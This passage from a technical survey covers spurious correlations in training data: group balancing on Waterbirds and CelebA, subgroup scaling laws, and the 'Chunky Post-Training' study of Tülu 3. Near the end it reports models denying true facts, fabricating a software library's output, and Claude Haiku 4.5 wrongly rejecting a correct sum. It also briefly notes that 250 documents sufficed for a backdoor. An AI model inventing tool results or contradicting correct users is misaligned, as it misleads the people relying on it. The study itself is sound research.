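Sagawa and colleagues tested the explanation by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. This left 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images and 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Larger models now did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on this 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on the full dataset with weighted examples.

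The procedure also discards counterexamples. In Waterbirds, it removes 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, so the number of counterexamples falls from 240 to 112 while their share rises from 5% to 50%. If only the number mattered, the result should be worse. But at 50%, the background no longer helps a model predict the type of bird. The experiment shows that the share can matter, though it does not identify a critical share between 5% and 50%.

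Idrissi and colleagues compared such simple remedies with more elaborate ones on four datasets. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and repeated each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is the natural language inference dataset, here with negation words as the shortcut, and CivilComments consists of online comments labeled for toxicity.

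| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no balancing | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Discard until classes are equal | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Discard until groups are equal | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Sample groups equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) continually shifts weight to the groups with the highest loss. Discarding data until the groups were equal in size did about as well on three of the four datasets, and an epoch took 5 minutes instead of 39.

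The Waterbirds column allows a comparison of number and fraction that Idrissi and colleagues do not make explicit. Equalising the classes means discarding landbirds at random until 1,113 remain. About 56 of those are on water, which happens to be the number of landbirds on water left when the groups are equalised.

| Waterbirds training set | Counterexamples | Majority images | Share of counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy |
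|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 240 | 4,555 | 5% | 85.5% |
| Equal classes | about 112 | about 2,114 | 5% | 82.4% |
| Equal groups | 112 | 112 | 50% | 89.1% |

Between the first two rows, the number of counterexamples halves while their share stays the same, and accuracy falls by 3.1 points. Accuracy rises by 6.7 points between the last two rows, where the number of counterexamples stays the same but the number of majority images falls to a twentieth. Both the number and the share of counterexamples therefore seem to matter here. The 3.1-point drop is the weaker evidence, because a smaller dataset may lower accuracy for other reasons and the standard deviations were 1.0 and 1.7 points.

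The CelebA results fit a simple dilution effect less well. Equalising the classes kept all 1,387 blond men and raised their share from 0.9% to 2.9%, but accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose only when their share reached 25%.

With all the Waterbirds data and no balancing, Sagawa and colleagues' models got about 56% of the worst group right, and Idrissi and colleagues' got 85.5%. Both studies used the same images, so neither the number nor the fraction of counterexamples explains the difference. Idrissi and colleagues adjusted the weights of a whole pre-trained network and chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 10.4 points for training on equal groups, averaged over the four datasets. A developer who has only a few hundred counterexamples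 may therefore gain more from using some of them for validation than from adding all of them to the training data.

### Sampling groups equally often

A developer can instead keep all the majority examples and sample each group equally often. As with importance weights, the benefit faded in long training runs. When Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping or strong regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with equal sampling, but by only 1.5 points when they discarded majority examples.

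Early stopping makes the two methods more alike than they look. The best run with equal sampling on Waterbirds lasted three epochs, or about 3,600 draws from each group. By then the network had been trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but had never been trained on roughly a third of the landbirds on land, which in effect discarded those images.

Discarding examples to balance the groups works poorly when the shortcut affects only a few examples. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, and equalising the six groups removes 96% of the data. Training on the rest gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, barely above ordinary training, while group DRO reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing removed too much of the data the network needed to learn the task itself.

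A developer can train a network on all the data and balance only the examples used to train the last layer, as Qiu and colleagues did in their parity tasks. Sagawa and colleagues used a similar method for their Waterbirds models. They kept the image-processing network fixed and trained a classifier on its output, for which 224 images were enough.

### Why extreme examples matter

Memorisation is one explanation for why discarding data helps. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer another in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, and it applies even to a classifier with a single input. They first consider two classes of unequal size. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values, so the larger class extends further towards the smaller one and shifts the boundary in that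 direction.

For normally distributed inputs, the most extreme of n examples lies roughly at the point that a single example exceeds with probability 1/n. This is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean for 100 examples and 3.72 for 10,000. With 100 minority examples and 10,000 majority examples, the boundary is off centre by half the difference between these distances, or 0.70 standard deviations. Increasing the majority to a million examples raises this error to 1.21. Also increasing the minority to 10,000, which restores the original ratio of 1 to 100, lowers it to 0.52. Keeping the error at 0.70 with a million majority examples requires about 2,600 minority examples. The number needed therefore grows 26-fold while the majority grows 100-fold, a slope of about 0.7 on logarithmic axes, which is between the predictions of the number and fraction hypotheses.

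Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal in size moves the boundary back to the centre. But if the inputs are spread evenly over a fixed range, both classes soon contain examples near the edge, so discarding makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups within classes and report supporting results on Waterbirds and CelebA. The theory assumes that a boundary can separate the training data perfectly. For normal distributions, this means that the class averages must move further apart as the dataset grows.

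The standard sample-size bound cannot predict any of this, because discarding examples leaves more rules that fit the data. Discarding examples helps because training selects one particular rule from those that fit.

Balancing has no effect for some groups. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while keeping the total constant. A model for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not they appeared in the fine-tuning data, but a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: how rare a group was in the original training data, how badly the starting model did on it, and how unbalanced its labels were.

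If two groups of the same class look nearly identical in the starting model's internal representation, changing their proportions has little effect on a retrained last layer's predictions for either group. The paper proves this for a fixed representation. A developer can therefore measure how far apart the groups are in that representation before paying for more data. But age and image source are not necessarily shortcuts, and because the total number of examples is fixed, number and fraction again change together.

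### The subgroup scaling law

Rolf and colleagues approximate the loss on a group as σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ, where n_g is the number of examples from that group and n is the number from all groups together. The first term describes how much the group gains from its own examples, and the second how much it gains from the whole dataset. In their fits, the balance between the two terms can differ completely between datasets.

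In one task, a network classifies pictures by whether they show something that moves through the air (a bird or a plane) or over land (a horse or a car). For animals, σ is 1.9, p is 0.47, τ is practically zero and δ is 0.0011. In another, a model predicts the star rating of a book review. For history books, σ is 0.16, p is 0.074, τ is 2.5, q is 0.37 and δ is 0.41. The table gives the expected error for the pictures and the average error in stars for the reviews.

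| Training data | Group's own term | Total term | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals among 10,000 pictures | 0.140 | 0 | 0.001 | 14.2% |
| 1,000 more animals | 0.101 | 0 | 0.001 | 10.2% |
| 1,000 more vehicles instead | 0.140 | 0 | 0.001 | 14.2% |
| 5,000 history reviews among 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.41 | 0.584 stars |
| 5,000 more history reviews | 0.013 | 0.147 | 0.41 | 0.570 stars |
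| 5,000 more fantasy reviews instead | 0.014 | 0.147 | 0.41 | 0.571 stars |

Only the number of animal pictures matters for animals, whereas almost any review helps equally for history reviews, presumably because readers praise and criticise both genres in similar words. The fraction itself has no effect in either case, but neither case includes a deliberate conflict between two features. The labels in the picture task were balanced across animals and vehicles, so adding vehicles did not favour a shortcut.

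The fraction matters again when a developer has a fixed budget of examples and wants the lowest average loss. According to the formula, the best share for a group is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. With two groups, equal σ and p = 0.5, a group that is 10% of the population should be about 19% of the training data. The formula does not include the budget's size, so the best share is the same for a thousand examples as for a million, even though each group's loss depends on counts.

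Using the formula for planning is risky. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, then used it to find the mixture of genres that would minimise the loss on the worse-off genre in a new dataset of 40,000. Across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

### How larger datasets fail to help

If extra data from the same source always contain some counterexamples, a developer who needs a certain number can get them by collecting enough data. Adding only majority examples contributes no counterexamples, and can make large models that memorise more likely to learn the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data" when the goal is high worst-group accuracy.

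Collecting more data from a source cannot help if the source contains no counterexamples. If a company documents all its code in Spanish and writes everything else in English, even ten million of its texts will contain none. A sample without counterexamples cannot prove that the source has none, since they may just be rare. If the source does have none, the developer has to write them or find another source.

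A correlation can also persist when counterexamples are plentiful. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should reveal the answer in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or negated. They model biased data collection as a person who draws examples from an ideal, balanced source and rejects some of them. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the person discards the review with probability r and draws again. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

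1/(2 − r).

If r is 5%, this is 51.3%. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the bias unchanged.

More occurrences do make the bias easier for a statistical test, or a learner, to detect. A word that occurs n times shows a significant bias once its share exceeds ½ + z/(2√n), where z depends on how strict the test is. Gardner and colleagues divided a 1% significance level by 28,000 words, which makes z about 5. For a word that occurs 100 times, the share must then exceed about 75%. The threshold falls to 52.5% for 10,000 occurrences and 50.25% for a million. The 5% rejection rate becomes detectable after roughly 37,000 occurrences, when more than 18,000 of the reviews with "amazing" are negative.

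Such a bias is weak, since a share of 51.3% shifts the log-odds by only 0.05 nats. More data makes the estimate of this shift more precise but does not make the shift larger. But a long text contains many words, and twenty independent words with the same bias would add up to about 1 nat, enough to move a prediction from 50% to 73%. A model that detects the intended feature clearly would hardly be affected.

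Gardner and colleagues checked whether trained models pick up these small imbalances. They gave natural language inference models a single word instead of a sentence pair, and compared words with strong statistical evidence of bias to words with little. In a model trained on the large SNLI dataset, the biased words raised the average probability of the associated label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points, depending on the label. In a model trained on the RTE dataset, the increase for entailment was 2.2 points. Because the models had no other input, these figures probably exaggerate the words' influence in full sentences.

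Adding a second source can introduce a correlation that neither source contains alone. Rolf and colleagues studied skin images collected from several medical studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Anything typical of that study's images, such as the camera or the lighting, therefore predicted a benign lesion. Leaving the study out of training raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. Rolf and colleagues suggest that changed proportions of benign and malignant images explain part of such gains. The scaling formula cannot describe a loss that rises as images are added, whatever the cause.

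The remaining limit is the floor, δ. For history reviews, it accounts for 0.41 of the 0.584 stars of error, and more reviews would not remove it, since two readers with the same opinion may give different ratings. The fitted floor is not always reliable. For fantasy reviews, the estimate was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72 stars. Measured error can also be low when the labels are wrong. If annotators judge by the language and mark Spanish prose as code, the model will learn their mistake more reliably from a larger dataset, and a test set labelled by the same people will not reveal it.

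### Correlations between blocks of post-training data

In post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained language model into an assistant, developers combine many separate datasets for mathematics, programming, refusals and other behaviours. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined what models learn from the differences between these datasets. They built one tool that searches for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately, and another that searches for training examples that could have taught the behaviour. They applied the second to Tülu 3, a model whose developers at the research institute Ai2 published all of its post-training data.

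One block of about 11,000 prompts teaches Tülu 3 to contradict users who are wrong. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true statements in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The intended feature was whether the claim is false, but the model used the form of the question as a shortcut.

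The 250 prompts are about 0.03% of the 940,000 in the mixture. In another case, 220 prompts that teach the model who created it led it to say that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. Both counts are close to the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, and here too most of the mixture is unrelated to the behaviour. But if hardly any other prompts ask about inventors or the makers of AI models, the examples that teach the shortcut make up nearly all of the relevant data. Adding a million programming questions would lower their share of the mixture but add no counterexamples.

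Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of invention prompts in which false claims were rejected and true claims were answered correctly. Removing rejections and adding true claims, which are counterexamples, each made the models deny true facts less often. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case. Removing the rest of the block that teaches contradiction also reduced how often they denied true facts, so examples in other formats had contributed to the mistake.

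In a second set of training runs, the fraction came close to deciding what the model learned. More than 100,000 of the training examples are two-part mathematics questions, and 93% of their answers include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues varied the number of examples with the phrase and the number from which they had deleted it. The model learned to use the phrase with a probability that depended on both numbers. Nothing in the question indicates whether the phrase should follow, so a calibrated model can only match the proportion. For the invention questions, by contrast, a model that knows the history can use a rule that gets every example right.

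Some of these shortcuts reduced accuracy. The answers in one mathematics dataset often call a software library that Tülu 3 cannot run, and 23% of the dataset's prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often, made up the library's output, and got more answers wrong. They also rewrote logic questions in the style of a dataset whose prompts ask for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, changed little.

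Later training and greater size did not remove the learned correlations. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues could not predict which. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the correlations from the same data. The search tool also found inappropriate behaviour in commercial models from late 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which called 5 + 8 = 13 incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. The training data of those models are not public, so the cause of their behaviour is a guess.

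A developer who checks each block separately can easily miss such correlations. LaTeX looks normal in a mathematics dataset, but only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets in the mixture contain any.
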